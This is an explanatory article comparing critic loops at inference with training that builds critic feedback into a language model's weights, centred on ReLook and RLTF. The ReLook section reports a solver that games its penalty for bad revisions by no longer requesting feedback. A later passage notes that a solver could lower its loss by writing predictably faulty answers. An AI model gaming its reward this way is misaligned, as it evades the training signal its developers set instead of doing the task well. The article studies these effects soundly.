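# Reflection trained into a language model compared with an external critic at inference time

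## What a critic loop is and what it means to train it into a model

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on the text in its prompt and on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. Criticism can improve an answer through either the prompt or the weights. In a critic loop, one model answers a request, a second model writes feedback on the answer, and the first model tries again with that feedback in its prompt. Developers can instead use the criticism during training to build its benefit into the weights, so that they can drop the critic afterwards. This is called internalisation.

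The model that does the task is the solver (papers also call it the policy, generator, learner or student). The model that comments is the critic, or a verifier if it also accepts or rejects the answer. A loop between them requires extra model calls in every round, and the critic is sometimes much larger than the solver, so it is useful in practice to know how much of the improvement remains without the critic.

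Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a model keeps part of the improvement from a critic after the critic is removed, though the share depends heavily on the baseline. *ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write web pages with help from a critic that received screenshots. On one set of 300 tasks, the model without its critic kept about 61% of the improvement when measured from the original, untrained model, but about 18% when measured from a model trained on reward alone. In mathematics, *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) started with a solver that reward training could improve no further and raised its first attempts from 23.7% correct to 31.2%. Up to twenty rounds with a verifier took the newly trained solver to 43.3%, so its first attempts kept about 38% of the total gain.

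### One web page, four arrangements

Suppose a user asks for a sign-up page with an email field and a Submit button. The solver writes valid code, but the code places the button at a fixed distance from the top of the page, and in a browser the button covers half of the email field.

In the single-answer arrangement, the user gets the broken page after one call to the model. This first attempt, or round 0, is the baseline that every other arrangement has to improve on.

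A self-critique loop returns the page to the same model with an instruction to list the page's faults, then asks for a revision in a third call. The model may catch the overlap, but to do so it has to work out from the code where each element will land, which is what it got wrong the first time. It may just as easily list the label's colour as a fault, change that, and leave the button where it was.

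In an external critic loop a separate model comments on the page. If that critic receives a screenshot, it has evidence that the solver lacks, and its comment can be as plain as "the button covers the email field; move it below." The solver then gets the request, its old page and the comment, and rewrites the code. Wu and Raghunathan set the procedure out formally, with x for the problem, G for the solver, V for the verifier and "~" for "sampled from":

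y₀ ~ G(· | x)

(vᵣ, fᵣ) ~ V(· | x, yᵣ₋₁)

yᵣ ~ G(· | x, yᵣ₋₁, fᵣ)

Here y₀ is the first attempt, vᵣ is the verdict in round r (accept or reject), and fᵣ is the written feedback. The loop stops at the first acceptance or after a fixed number of rounds. If G and V are the same model with different prompts, the three lines also describe a self-critique loop.

The fourth arrangement moves the criticism into training. The solver produces thousands of pages, some with overlapping elements, and criticism of those pages helps to adjust its weights. When the user's request arrives, the model answers once, without a critic or a second round. If the training worked, the button sits under the field. Nobody has commented on this particular page, so the model needs to have learned something general about how layouts go wrong, not just how to move one button.

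Training on criticism can also make a model better at the self-critique loop, because it has learned to write the sort of comment the critic used to write. A single score may not show whether the model has improved at this or at its first attempts. In ReLook, for example, the model still edits its own page for up to three rounds after the developers remove the critic, so its 61% score includes the effect of revision and doesn't show how good its first drafts are.

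### How criticism gets into the weights

The solver learns nothing lasting from a critic loop, because the critique exists only in the prompt. *ICRL* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that a model may succeed on a task with a critique in its prompt and then fail the same task without it. Training the solver inside the loop doesn't necessarily help either. When Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, applied ordinary reinforcement learning to a two-turn exchange, second attempts improved but first attempts hardly did. A likely reason is that a solver can earn its reward by using feedback well, which puts little pressure on its first attempt. Wu and Raghunathan did see first attempts improve under such training, to their own surprise, so this argument doesn't settle the matter. Still, most methods add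 a training objective that directly targets answers written without criticism, and they draw on a small set of techniques.

**Distillation** trains a student model to match a teacher. The teacher is often a larger model, but it can be the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as a critique or a worked solution. In that case, the teacher's advantage comes only from the extra information.

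To match a teacher closely, one needs a measure of how far apart two models are in their predictions. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. **Kullback–Leibler divergence** compares two such distributions, p and q:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ p(i) log( p(i) / q(i) )

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree exactly and grows as they differ. Suppose the next token in the sign-up page decides whether the button gets a fixed position or follows the normal flow of the page. A teacher that has the critic's comment in its prompt gives "normal flow" a probability of 0.9 and "fixed" 0.1, while the student gives each 0.5. The divergence is about 0.37 with the teacher first and about 0.51 with the student first. Putting the teacher first mainly penalises the student for giving too little probability to tokens the teacher rates as likely, whereas putting the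 student first penalises it for giving probability to tokens the teacher rates as unlikely. Li and colleagues put the teacher first for the critic's comments. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, put the student first in their main loss, but found training steadier with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant that compares each distribution with the average of the two.

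Often the trainer has only the teacher's text and not its probabilities. **Cross-entropy** covers that case. For a critique c of an attempt y at a problem x, the loss is

−Σₜ log p(cₜ | x, y, earlier tokens of c)

The student is given the real critique up to each point and predicts the next token. Its cross-entropy loss is the negative natural log of the probability it assigns to the actual token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. If the teacher's full distribution is available, cross-entropy and KL(teacher ‖ student) differ only by the teacher's entropy, which doesn't depend on the student, so both give the same gradients. Some methods add a loss of this kind on the critic's words to their main objective, with a small weight.

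It also matters whose text the student trains on. Training is **on-policy** if the student generated the text and **off-policy** if something else did. Wu and Raghunathan explain that a student trained only on its teacher's text has to continue its own text when it is used. Once it strays a little from what the teacher would write, it faces openings it never saw in training, and it may stray further. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write the text and the teacher assess each token. In their experiments, this improved a verifier where plain fine-tuning on the teacher's text did not, though they make no general claim and note that researchers still disagree about the wider question.

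A solver's corrected page falls between on-policy and off-policy text, because the solver wrote it but had a critique in the prompt. In the notation of Lin and colleagues, the page comes from π(y | q, c) rather than π(y | q), where π is the solver, q the request and c the critique. Training on such pages unchanged can reinforce behaviour that makes sense only with the critique in view. Many of the technical differences among the methods come from how they handle this mismatch.

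Finally there is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and a score decides which attempts to encourage. The usual algorithm in this literature is **GRPO**, group-relative policy optimisation. For each request the solver makes a group of attempts, and each attempt i gets a reward rᵢ. The algorithm then computes how much better or worse than its group each attempt was:

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + δ)

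where δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If four versions of the sign-up page score 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, the first has an advantage Â of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6 each. Training makes the tokens of the first page more probable and those of the others less so, by maximising the average over all tokens of

min( ρₜ Âᵢ , clip(ρₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε) Âᵢ )

The ratio ρₜ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated the attempt. Clipping removes any incentive to use a single batch to push that ratio outside a set band, which is plus or minus 20% in ReLook. Implementations vary. Hübotter and colleagues, for example, omit the division by the standard deviation.

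Much of the interest in criticism comes from a weakness in GRPO. If all four pages score zero, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Even when the scores differ, each attempt gets a single number, which applies equally to the misplaced button and to the hundred lines of code around it. Hübotter and colleagues note that reward training is on-policy but gives a weak signal, while distillation gives a detailed signal for each token but normally requires a strong teacher. A written criticism might provide that detail without the strong teacher.

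### The retained share

To compare methods that use different tasks and scales, it helps to express what survives as a fraction:

retained share = (internalised score − baseline) ÷ (critic-loop score − baseline)

The internalised score is what the trained solver achieves with no critic present. The share of the gain it retains without the critic can depend heavily on the chosen baseline. Suppose an untrained solver scores 40 on a test of web pages, and one trained on reward without any criticism scores 52. A solver trained with criticism scores 55 when it answers once and 60 when the critic is back in the loop. Measured from the untrained solver, it retains 15 of the 20 points gained, or 75%. Measured from the reward-trained solver, it retains 3 of 8, or 38%.

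The untrained baseline suits a developer who is deciding whether the whole training run can replace a critic. But the gain over that baseline includes what reward would have achieved without criticism, which is 12 of the 15 points in this example. The reward-trained baseline is a fairer test of whether reflection has moved into the weights, and a paper that reports only the untrained baseline will usually overstate the effect of criticism.

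The top of the scale can shift too, because in both ReLook and the mathematics experiment the critic-loop score comes from the newly trained solver, which may have improved both with feedback and without it. If the invented solver scored 70 with its critic instead of 60, its share against the untrained baseline would drop from 75% to 50%, even though its unaided answers were just as good. Where a critic adds only about a point over the baseline, the share is mostly noise.

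*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stricter standard. A model has internalised a slower procedure only if, with new weights, it gives the same output as that procedure on every input in less time. The fast and slow systems must also come from the same class of models, which separates internalisation from distillation in general. Even a retained share of 100% would not be enough to meet this standard, since two systems can have equal averages and fail on different tasks. In the paper's experiments, as small networks were trained to skip the written steps of a calculation, their accuracy fell on inputs from a different distribution. A retained share measured on tasks that resemble the training set may therefore be too high.

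### Where the idea came from

Training the effect of a prompt into a model is older than training on criticism. Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, had a prompt of fourteen sample conversations that made a model more helpful and honest, but it took up room in the model's limited context and cost computation on every use. Fine-tuning on the prompt itself would not do the same job. A model that has the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt expects 64 next, while a model fine-tuned on that list merely comes to expect lists of numbers. So they trained the model without the prompt to match the predictions of the original model with it:

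L(θ) = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ pθ(X) )

where C is the prompt, X ordinary text, p₀ the original model and pθ the one in training. They called this context distillation. On many of their tests it did about as well as the prompt. Human raters nevertheless preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which the researchers took as weak evidence of a small loss. Their C was also the easy case, because it was the same for every input. A critique depends on the attempt it criticises, and at the moment of a first attempt it does not exist yet.

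Constitutional AI (Bai et al., 2022) was one of the early methods to use criticism in training. In their survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) credit it with showing that models can evaluate outputs against written principles. In its critique-and-revise stage, these judgements shape the text the model then trains on, so the method was already a form of internalisation.

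Two well-known methods from 2023 do not change the model's weights. In Self-Refine (Madaan and colleagues), one model criticises its own output and revises it. Reflexion (Shinn and colleagues) stores the model's verbal feedback for use in later attempts. It reached 91% on the programming test HumanEval. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) contrasts both with its own procedure, in which no reflection carries over to the next attempt, so any benefit has to come from changes to the weights.

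Huang and colleagues then reported, also in 2023, that language models are poor at correcting their own reasoning. As *AInstein* (2025) summarises the finding, self-correction is brittle and can make results worse when nothing outside the model signals that the draft is wrong. Tayal and colleagues attribute this to shared blind spots. If an error comes from something the model does not know, its own feedback cannot supply the missing knowledge. Huang and colleagues had prompted models to criticise themselves, but more recent work also trains the criticism. Lin and colleagues, for instance, reward a critic when the solver's next attempt succeeds.

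## ReLook: a web-coding model that loses its visual critic after training

In October 2025, a group from Tencent, Peking University and Nanjing University released ReLook, the web-page method introduced earlier. Li and colleagues scored the same trained solver with and without its critic. They also trained a second solver using only the critic's scores, without written feedback. This second solver is the stricter of the two baselines for calculating the retained share.

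The solvers were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, two small text-only models. The critic, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, is about ten times their size and can also take images of the finished page as input. When the developers remove the critic, the solver no longer gets feedback from a larger model or feedback based on how the page looks.

### The loop during training

For each request, the solver writes a short plan and then the full code of a page. Its prompt instructs it to request feedback by printing a set marker unless it considers the page flawless. If the marker appears, a sandboxed browser loads the page and takes three full-page screenshots, one after loading and two at one-second intervals, so the critic can also judge movement. The critic receives the request, the code and the screenshots. It returns a written comment and a single score for all three images, and the solver revises the page with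 all of this in its prompt. Li and colleagues capped the exchange at three rounds.

The whole exchange forms one long text, which reinforcement-learning researchers call a trajectory:

o = t₁ c₁ m₁ t₂ c₂ m₂ … t_R c_R

Here t is the solver's plan, c its code, m the critic's comment and R the number of rounds. The reward for a trajectory is the average of its rounds' visual scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplied by a length factor. This factor is 1 up to 12,000 tokens and then falls linearly to 0 at 14,000, so a trajectory of 13,000 tokens loses half its reward. The length factor is meant to stop the solver from repeating itself.

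As a side effect, averaging the reward over the rounds puts at least some pressure on the model to write better first drafts, which matters for internalisation. A first draft that scores 0.3 followed by a revision that scores 0.4 earns 0.35, less than a first draft that scores 0.4 straight away.

If any required screenshot is invalid, because the page crashed or took too long, the reward is zero. Without this rule the critic might reward code that looks plausible but doesn't run. Early in training, however, only about 40% of pages rendered, so many attempts got no reward. Li and colleagues therefore added an instruction to every prompt to write code that a browser can execute. By the end of training about 80% of pages rendered. The main benchmark also gives zero to a page without a valid screenshot, so some of ReLook's improvement may come from more pages loading rather than from better layout.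 The published scores don't separate the two.

### Why a penalty for bad revisions backfired

A small solver can receive a good comment and still make its page worse, which Li and colleagues call behavioural collapse. When they made the untrained Qwen solver keep revising with the critic's comments, its scores began to fall after two or three rounds.

The first remedy was a negative reward whenever a revision scored below the previous version. But feedback was optional, and the solver learned to avoid the penalty by no longer requesting it, which was easier than revising well. Training moved back towards ordinary reinforcement learning on single drafts, and performance got worse.

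For example, suppose a first draft scores 0.30 and a revision is equally likely to score 0.40 or 0.20. If the solver requests feedback, its expected score is still 0.30, and any penalty for bad revisions lowers it, so the solver does better by leaving the draft alone.

Li and colleagues replaced the penalty with Forced Optimization, a rule that adds a revision to the trajectory only if it scores strictly higher than the best version so far. Otherwise the training program discards the revision and the solver tries again. After ten failed attempts in a round, the trajectory ends with its best version. In the example, the chance of ten failures in a row is about one in a thousand, so nearly every trajectory in which the model requests feedback now earns a reward of 0.35 instead of 0.30. Because GRPO compares trajectories within a group, this higher reward makes the model more likely to request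 feedback. In the actual run, the number of reflection rounds rose before settling at about two.

The rule has some drawbacks. Discarded revisions never enter the trajectory, so the solver gets no direct signal that they were bad. The critic also scores each attempt only once, with no margin for error. If its scores vary by chance, ten tries give a mediocre revision several opportunities to get a lucky score. Li and colleagues checked part of this by allowing a single try per round. On ArtifactsBench-Lite, a set of 300 web tasks scored out of 100, the model scored 25.84 without the rule, 26.98 with a single try and 27.88 with up to ten. A single try therefore kept a little over half of the rule's benefit.

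### The training objective

On the solver's own tokens, ReLook maximises the GRPO objective, with a term that keeps the solver close to its original self:

J = (1 / Σᵢ|oᵢ|) Σᵢ Σₜ [ min( ρᵢₜ Âᵢₜ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε) Âᵢₜ ) − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ]

The sums run over the eight trajectories the solver produces for each request and over the tokens in each trajectory. The ratio ρ and the clipping work as described earlier, with ε = 0.2. The advantage compares each trajectory with its group, as before, but is limited to between −2 and 2. Every token the solver wrote in a trajectory gets the same advantage, regardless of round. π_ref is the solver before training, and Li and colleagues tried values of β from 0.01 to 0.05.

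The critic's comments are part of each trajectory, but the solver didn't write them. Plain GRPO would make the critic's words more probable after a good trajectory and less probable after a bad one, even if the comment was right and the solver failed to act on it. ReLook therefore masks the critic's tokens so that they don't contribute to the training loss.

With masking alone, the solver would train on a great many comments without ever learning to write one. A second loss deals with this:

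L_distill = (1/|M|) Σ_{t∈M} KL( q_t ‖ p_θ(· | x≤t) )

M is the set of positions that hold the critic's tokens, q_t is the critic's distribution over the next token at position t, and p_θ is the solver's distribution given the text up to there. The full loss combines the two:

L = −J + γ L_distill

J has a minus sign because training minimises L. The default weight γ is 0.1, and Li and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 0.3.

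In the earlier sign-up example, the critic's comment starts with "the button". The critic has the screenshot, so it gives a high probability to "covers" as the next word, while the solver might spread its probability over a dozen continuations. The loss moves the solver's distribution towards the critic's. Li and colleagues say the aim is to transfer "feedback style" so that the solver can reflect on its own later. This claim is modest, since a solver can learn that comments on sign-up pages often concern overlapping elements without being able to tell whether a particular button overlaps anything. The loss applies only to comments, not to page code, so it trains the self-critique loop directly and the first attempt at most indirectly.

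The Llama solver poses a technical problem because the divergence compares probabilities token by token, so both models have to choose from the same vocabulary. The Qwen solver and the Qwen critic belong to one family, but Llama has a different vocabulary. *SimCT* (2026) distinguishes two mismatches in such pairs. The models predict over different sets of tokens, and they may also split the same text at different places, so that the tokens no longer line up one to one. *ACTD* (2026) describes token-level divergence as inapplicable to such pairs unless one vocabulary is mapped onto the other.

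Two methods get around this problem. *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) compares the models on bytes instead of tokens, and *X-Token* (2026) projects one vocabulary into the other, with Llama models among its students. But Li and colleagues describe no such method, and they present a single loss for both solvers. They may have split the critic's text into Llama's tokens and trained on it with ordinary cross-entropy, which needs only the text. They may also have left the loss out for Llama, since they call it optional. In that case, Llama was trained without distillation and still kept a larger share of its gain than Qwen did.

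### Scores with the critic and without it

ArtifactsBench contains 1,825 tasks that involve building interactive pages, games and drawings. Li and colleagues used six subsets: a random sample of 300 (Lite), 305 simple pages, 413 games, 123 drawings in SVG (a code format for vector images), 447 web tasks and 75 simulations. The judge was Gemini-2.5-Pro, a different model from the training critic, which reduces the risk that a solver scores well only because it learned what its own critic rewards. Each score is an average of three runs. For comparison, GPT-4o scored 33.25 on Lite.

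The "critic removed" column of the table below gives results when the solver edits its own page for up to three rounds without screenshots. The last two columns give the retained share, measured first against the untrained solver and then against the solver trained on reward alone.

| Solver and task set | Untrained | Reward only | Critic removed | Critic kept | Share over untrained | Share over reward only |
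|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Lite | 21.59 | 24.89 | 25.44 | 27.88 | 61% | 18% |
| Qwen, simple pages | 30.70 | 32.64 | 33.29 | 34.12 | 76% | 44% |
| Qwen, games | 20.62 | 22.14 | 23.05 | 26.72 | 40% | 20% |
| Qwen, SVG | 17.70 | 18.87 | 18.92 | 20.92 | 38% | 2% |
| Qwen, web | 25.69 | 26.73 | 27.11 | 28.31 | 54% | 24% |
| Qwen, simulations | 18.61 | 18.82 | 22.15 | 26.36 | 46% | 44% |
| Llama, Lite | 21.04 | 21.67 | 22.32 | 23.08 | 63% | 46% |
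| Llama, simple pages | 27.11 | 29.80 | 30.52 | 31.86 | 72% | 35% |
| Llama, games | 19.25 | 20.61 | 21.18 | 22.04 | 69% | 40% |
| Llama, SVG | 20.33 | 21.64 | 22.41 | 22.74 | 86% | 70% |
| Llama, web | 21.91 | 23.15 | 24.03 | 25.42 | 60% | 39% |
| Llama, simulations | 19.18 | 20.44 | 22.97 | 24.52 | 71% | 62% |

Li and colleagues write that the solver retains "most of the gains" without its critic. If gains are measured from the untrained solver, this is true in nine of the twelve rows, and the exceptions are Qwen's games, drawings and simulations. If they are measured from the solver trained on reward alone, it is true in only two rows, both for Llama. The claim is therefore fair for ReLook as a whole on most kinds of task, but it overstates how much of the gain from reflection alone remains.

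Llama kept a larger share of its gain than Qwen when the critic was removed, mainly because the critic had added less to its scores. Averaged over the six sets, each solver without the critic scored about one point higher than its reward-only counterpart. Putting the critic back added another 2.4 points for Qwen and 1.0 for Llama. Some of the individual shares are also based on little evidence. Llama's 70% on SVG is a share of a 1.1-point gain on 123 drawings, and the scores have no error bars.

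The simulations give stronger evidence that training with written comments taught the solvers something that scores could not. Training with reward alone raised Qwen's simulation score only from 18.61 to 18.82, whereas the ReLook solver reached 22.15 without its critic. Llama shows a similar pattern. However, there are only 75 simulation tasks, and on Qwen's drawings the two solvers differ by only 0.05 points.

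In the preprint, Li and colleagues report that ReLook helps most on visually demanding tasks and only modestly on simple pages. The table supports this for Qwen's games and simulations but not for Llama. With the critic present, Llama gained 4.75 points on simple pages and 2.41 on drawings. Qwen also gained less on the web subset than on the simple pages.

In a blind comparison, five annotators also tried out pages from the trained and untrained Qwen solvers on 100 tasks. They preferred the trained solver's page on 50, the untrained solver's on 20, and neither on 30. They didn't compare the solver with and without its critic, so the retained shares depend entirely on the model judge.

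### Tests on which neither version had a critic

The paper also includes two benchmarks in which programs check whether a page works. Li and colleagues ran the Qwen solver without the critic on both, even for the results labelled as having one. The two rows of results are therefore identical, with the solver passing 67.50% of FullStack-Bench-Html and 4.20% of Web-Bench, which simulates longer web projects. Because both rows describe the same procedure, they don't show whether the model performs as well without the critic as with it.

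These results are still useful because they show what training achieved without a critic at inference. On FullStack-Bench-Html, Qwen scored 65.00% before training, 63.25% after reward-only training and 67.50% after ReLook training. Llama scored 57.50%, 61.75% and 63.75%, respectively. On Web-Bench the order was the same for both solvers, although all scores were below 5%.

In the 2026 conference version, Li and colleagues added an experiment with better critics. They trained the Qwen solver with Qwen3-VL-32B, a newer model less than half the size of the original critic. The Lite score rose from 27.88 to 32.95, though a better critic also helps at inference. The solver's scores also rose on the two benchmarks it completes without a critic, to 72.50% on FullStack-Bench-Html and 8.35% on Web-Bench, assuming Li and colleagues ran them as before. Training with an 8-billion-parameter critic from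 the same new family gave scores between those for the original critic and Qwen3-VL-32B, at 68.75% and 5.48%.

It seems, then, that a better critic in training leaves a better solver behind.

That is the paper's best evidence of internalisation, though it doesn't show what the solver internalised. The critic supplies both scores and comments, and more accurate scores would improve training even without the comments.

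The training lowered the Qwen solver's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of general programming problems, from 0.213 to 0.198. Li and colleagues call the new score competitive, but it is a drop of about 7%.

### What the comparison leaves open

The most obvious missing run is one with γ = 0, which would remove the loss on the critic's words. Li and colleagues designed that loss to prepare the solver to work without the critic, but they never report a score without it or separate results for the different weights they tried. Their ablation (a test that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes) covers the visual reward, the zero for invalid pages and the acceptance rule. The solver might have done just as well without the critic even if it had never learned to imitate the critic's comments.

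The reward-only baseline's score on Lite, 24.89, also appears in the ablation as the score of a model trained with the visual reward but without the zero for invalid pages. Adding the zero raises the score to 25.84, which is higher than the 25.44 of the full ReLook solver without its critic. Li and colleagues don't say whether the model that scored 25.84 used the critic at inference. If it didn't, then a stricter reward with no acceptance rule does better than ReLook without its critic, and the retained share on Lite would fall from 18% to below zero. If it did, the two scores aren't comparable. In either case, the 0.55-point difference between the critic-free solver and the reward-only one could come from the zero for invalid pages rather than from reflection.

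Li and colleagues also give no separate score for first drafts, which the solver still edits after the critic is removed. Their description of the method says that screenshots are disabled at this stage, so the solver edits its code without seeing the result. The Qwen and Llama models couldn't have used an image anyway. The introduction calls this step "render, self-edit", which wrongly suggests that the solver gets some information from the browser.

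*IntroSVG* (2026) uses one model to both draw and criticise, but a renderer turns each drawing into an image for the model to see before it writes the critique. It therefore has no separate critic but keeps the images. ReLook removes both after training, so we can't tell from its scores how much of the loss comes from removing the images and how much from removing the 72-billion-parameter critic.

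A developer who wants to avoid training could pair an untrained solver with the critic, but the paper shows how this performs only as a curve over successive rounds. The scores come from the training critic instead of Gemini, so they aren't comparable with those in the table, and one can't tell how close to 27.88 an untrained solver would get with the critic's help.

Both solvers in the main comparison are small. Li and colleagues also applied ReLook to a third solver, Qwen3-VL-8B, which accepts images and scored 35.83 on Lite, but they report no untrained, reward-only or critic-free score for it. It is unclear whether a much stronger solver would keep more of its critic's benefit, or have less to gain from a critic in the first place.

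### Later experiments with web pages

Three papers from 2026 fill some of these gaps, although none repeats the whole comparison. The closest is *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation*, in which a 14-billion-parameter solver revised its pages over three cycles using comments on both the screenshot and the code. The researchers then fine-tuned the solver on the results of this loop with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and scored only its first attempts, with no self-editing.

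On a ten-point scale, the untrained solver's first attempts scored 5.24. The third cycle with the critic scored 5.69, and the fine-tuned solver scored 5.47 by itself, about half of that gain. Taking the best version of each page from any cycle raises the loop's score to 6.17 and lowers the solver's share of the gain to a quarter. This comparison favors the loop, because the best version is picked after the judge has scored them all, and a single answer allows no such choice. Both shares are measured against the untrained baseline, and there was no reward-only run.

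In the same experiment, the untrained solver's score rose by only 1.5% when it revised its page without feedback, compared with 6.2% after one cycle with the critic. ReLook's solver was trained to revise, so it may do better, but editing without feedback is not a reliable source of large gains.

The fine-tuned solver also retained its gains unevenly, keeping about 54% of the third cycle's gain in aesthetic quality but only 17% of the gain on whether the visible page does what the user asked. This resembles ReLook's Qwen results, where the solver kept more of the gain on simple pages than on games and drawings. General aesthetic quality seems to transfer more easily than the ability to build a particular page correctly.

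*Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Visual Feedback* (Dong, 2026) provides the kind of reward-only control that ReLook needs. The solver, Qwen3-VL-8B, writes a page, and a copy with the same weights receives the rendered image or a table of its defects. The copy assesses the solver's code token by token, and training moves the solver towards those assessments. The two share a vocabulary because they are the same model. The loss applies to the code, so it targets first attempts directly, whereas ReLook's loss applies to comments about the code.

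On Design2Code, a benchmark for generating code from screenshots, the untrained model scored 72.1. Reward training raised the score to 80.0, and reward training with visual feedback raised it to 82.6. The step that added feedback accounts for about a quarter of the total gain, and slightly less for charts and slides. In ReLook, the corresponding figure for Qwen on Lite is 0.55 of 3.85 points, or 14%. Dong's method also gives extra weight to the lines of code that caused a visible defect, so the added points don't come from feedback alone. It used no critic loop at inference, so there is no retained share to calculate.

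The third experiment separates first attempts from revisions. In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write a page, criticise it and revise it. Both during and after training, the critic has to find faults by reading the code, without test results or screenshots. It is rewarded for correctly identifying which requirements the page fails and, later in training, for comments that lead to better revisions. Because the automated browser tests are used only to determine these rewards, no evidence has to be taken away from the critic when training ends.

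With Qwen3.5-9B as the solver, the results on two benchmarks of working web pages were as follows.

| Version of the 9B solver | WebRise | WebGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, first attempt | 30.2 | 23.5 |
| Untrained, after its own critique | 32.8 | 31.1 |
| Trained only to write pages, first attempt | 36.9 | 23.0 |
| Trained on the whole loop, first attempt | 39.1 | 34.2 |
| Trained on the whole loop, after its own critique | 41.5 | 38.9 |

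First attempts account for 79% of the full gain on WebRise and 69% on WebGen-Bench when the gain is measured from the untrained solver, and for 48% and 70% when it is measured from the solver trained only to write pages. These shares are higher than most of ReLook's, and they apply to first attempts with no editing. However, the full gain is smaller here because it is measured up to the score with the solver's own loop, which uses no larger model or screenshots and so can add less that the solver lacks.

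Meng and colleagues also trained a version that revised its page with no critique in between. It scored 40.0 on WebRise, close to the full loop's 41.5, but only 26.7 on WebGen-Bench, compared with 38.9 for the full loop. Most of the benefit of revising therefore comes from a second try on WebRise but from the critique on WebGen-Bench. ReLook has no equivalent control, so any benefit from its self-edit rounds could come mainly from either one.

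The first-attempt results were less consistent in a larger model. Training a 27-billion-parameter solver on the loop raised its first-attempt score on WebRise from 39.3 to 50.2, which was 84% of the full gain. On WebGen-Bench, the score rose from 29.8 to 32.5, only 21% of the full gain. The untrained model scored higher there, at 38.1, when it criticised and revised its own page.

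## RLTF: training a model to predict the criticism it receives

Li and colleagues trained ReLook's solver with a loss on its critic's words, but did not compare it with a solver trained without that loss, so the loss's contribution is unknown. In February 2026, Song and colleagues, a group mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, ran such a comparison on puzzles, mathematics and creative writing. They call the setting reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF). A critic comments on the solver's answers during training, and afterwards the solver answers alone.

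The solver was Llama-3.1-8B, which ReLook also used. The critic was Qwen3-235B, a text model with about thirty times as many parameters. On mathematics and logic problems, the critic received only the problem and the solver's answer. It checked the answer step by step and wrote a critique of under 200 words, ending with a verdict of correct or incorrect. Unlike ReLook's critic, which had screenshots that its solver did not receive, this one had no extra evidence, so its only advantage was being a much better model.

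Each training exchange is one round of the critic loop, in which the model answers, receives a critique and revises its answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected sum of the rewards for the two answers, J = E[r₀ + r₁]. Song and colleagues want to raise r₀, the reward for the first answer, because most written feedback comes from people who won't be there once the model is in use. They tried two additions to this objective.

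### Feedback Modeling: learning the critic's words

The first addition, RLTF-FM, trains the solver to predict the critic's critique of its answer. The solver receives a prompt containing the problem x, its own answer and an instruction to write a critique, and training raises the probability of the critique that the critic actually wrote. The full objective is J − λ L_FM, where L_FM is the cross-entropy loss on the critic's words and λ = 0.2. In one of the paper's logic puzzles, the solver concludes that an islander called Avery tells the truth because of something Avery said, and the critic objects that this is circular. The loss trains the solver to produce that objection when given that answer.

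Because this loss needs only the critic's text, a Llama solver can learn from a Qwen critic despite their different vocabularies. The loss also treats the answer as fixed, so no gradient flows through the choice of answer. Otherwise, the solver could lower its loss by writing answers whose faults are easy to predict.

The idea predates large language models. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* traces it to dialogue systems from 2016 that improved their answers by learning to predict a teacher's replies to them.

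### Self Distillation: learning from the corrected answer

The second addition, RLTF-SD, ignores the critic's words and trains on the second answer. Suppose the solver gets a puzzle wrong, reads the critique and then gets it right. Training raises the probability of that corrected answer given the problem alone, with neither the first attempt nor the critique in the prompt:

g = (1/N) Σᵢ (r₁ⁱ − b) ∇ log π(y₁ⁱ | x)

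Here g is the direction in which training moves the weights, N is the number of exchanges per problem (eight in the experiments), y₁ⁱ is the second answer in exchange i, r₁ⁱ is its reward, and b is a baseline. This method reinforces whole answers according to their reward, whereas other methods match a feedback-informed model token by token. The second-turn prompt includes instructions to write a fresh solution without mentioning the critique, since a phrase like "as the critique points out" would make no sense in a first attempt.

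The corrected answers still come from a model that had a critique in its prompt. In theory, one can correct for this by multiplying each term by π(y₁ | x) / π(y₁ | x, y₀, c), the answer's probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. Song and colleagues measured this ratio on AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a high-school mathematics competition. For whole answers, the ratio's logarithm averaged about 142, which corresponds to a factor of roughly 10⁶². Weights that extreme make the gradient useless, and training was still unstable when they were limited by clipping. The final method omits the weights, which leaves some bias.

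The choice of baseline turned out to matter as well. GRPO would normally subtract the average reward of the answers it is training on, which here are the eight second answers, and it learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all the same. When each second answer succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of such a group is

p^N + (1−p)^N

With N = 8, the chance that all attempts in a group succeed or all fail is 0.8% at p = 0.5, 43% at p = 0.9 and 92% at p = 0.99. In a training batch of 32 groups, the solver would therefore learn nothing from about 14 groups at p = 0.9 and about 30 at p = 0.99. If the critic nearly always helped the solver correct its answer, the solver would have almost nothing to learn from, even if its first attempts were still failing.

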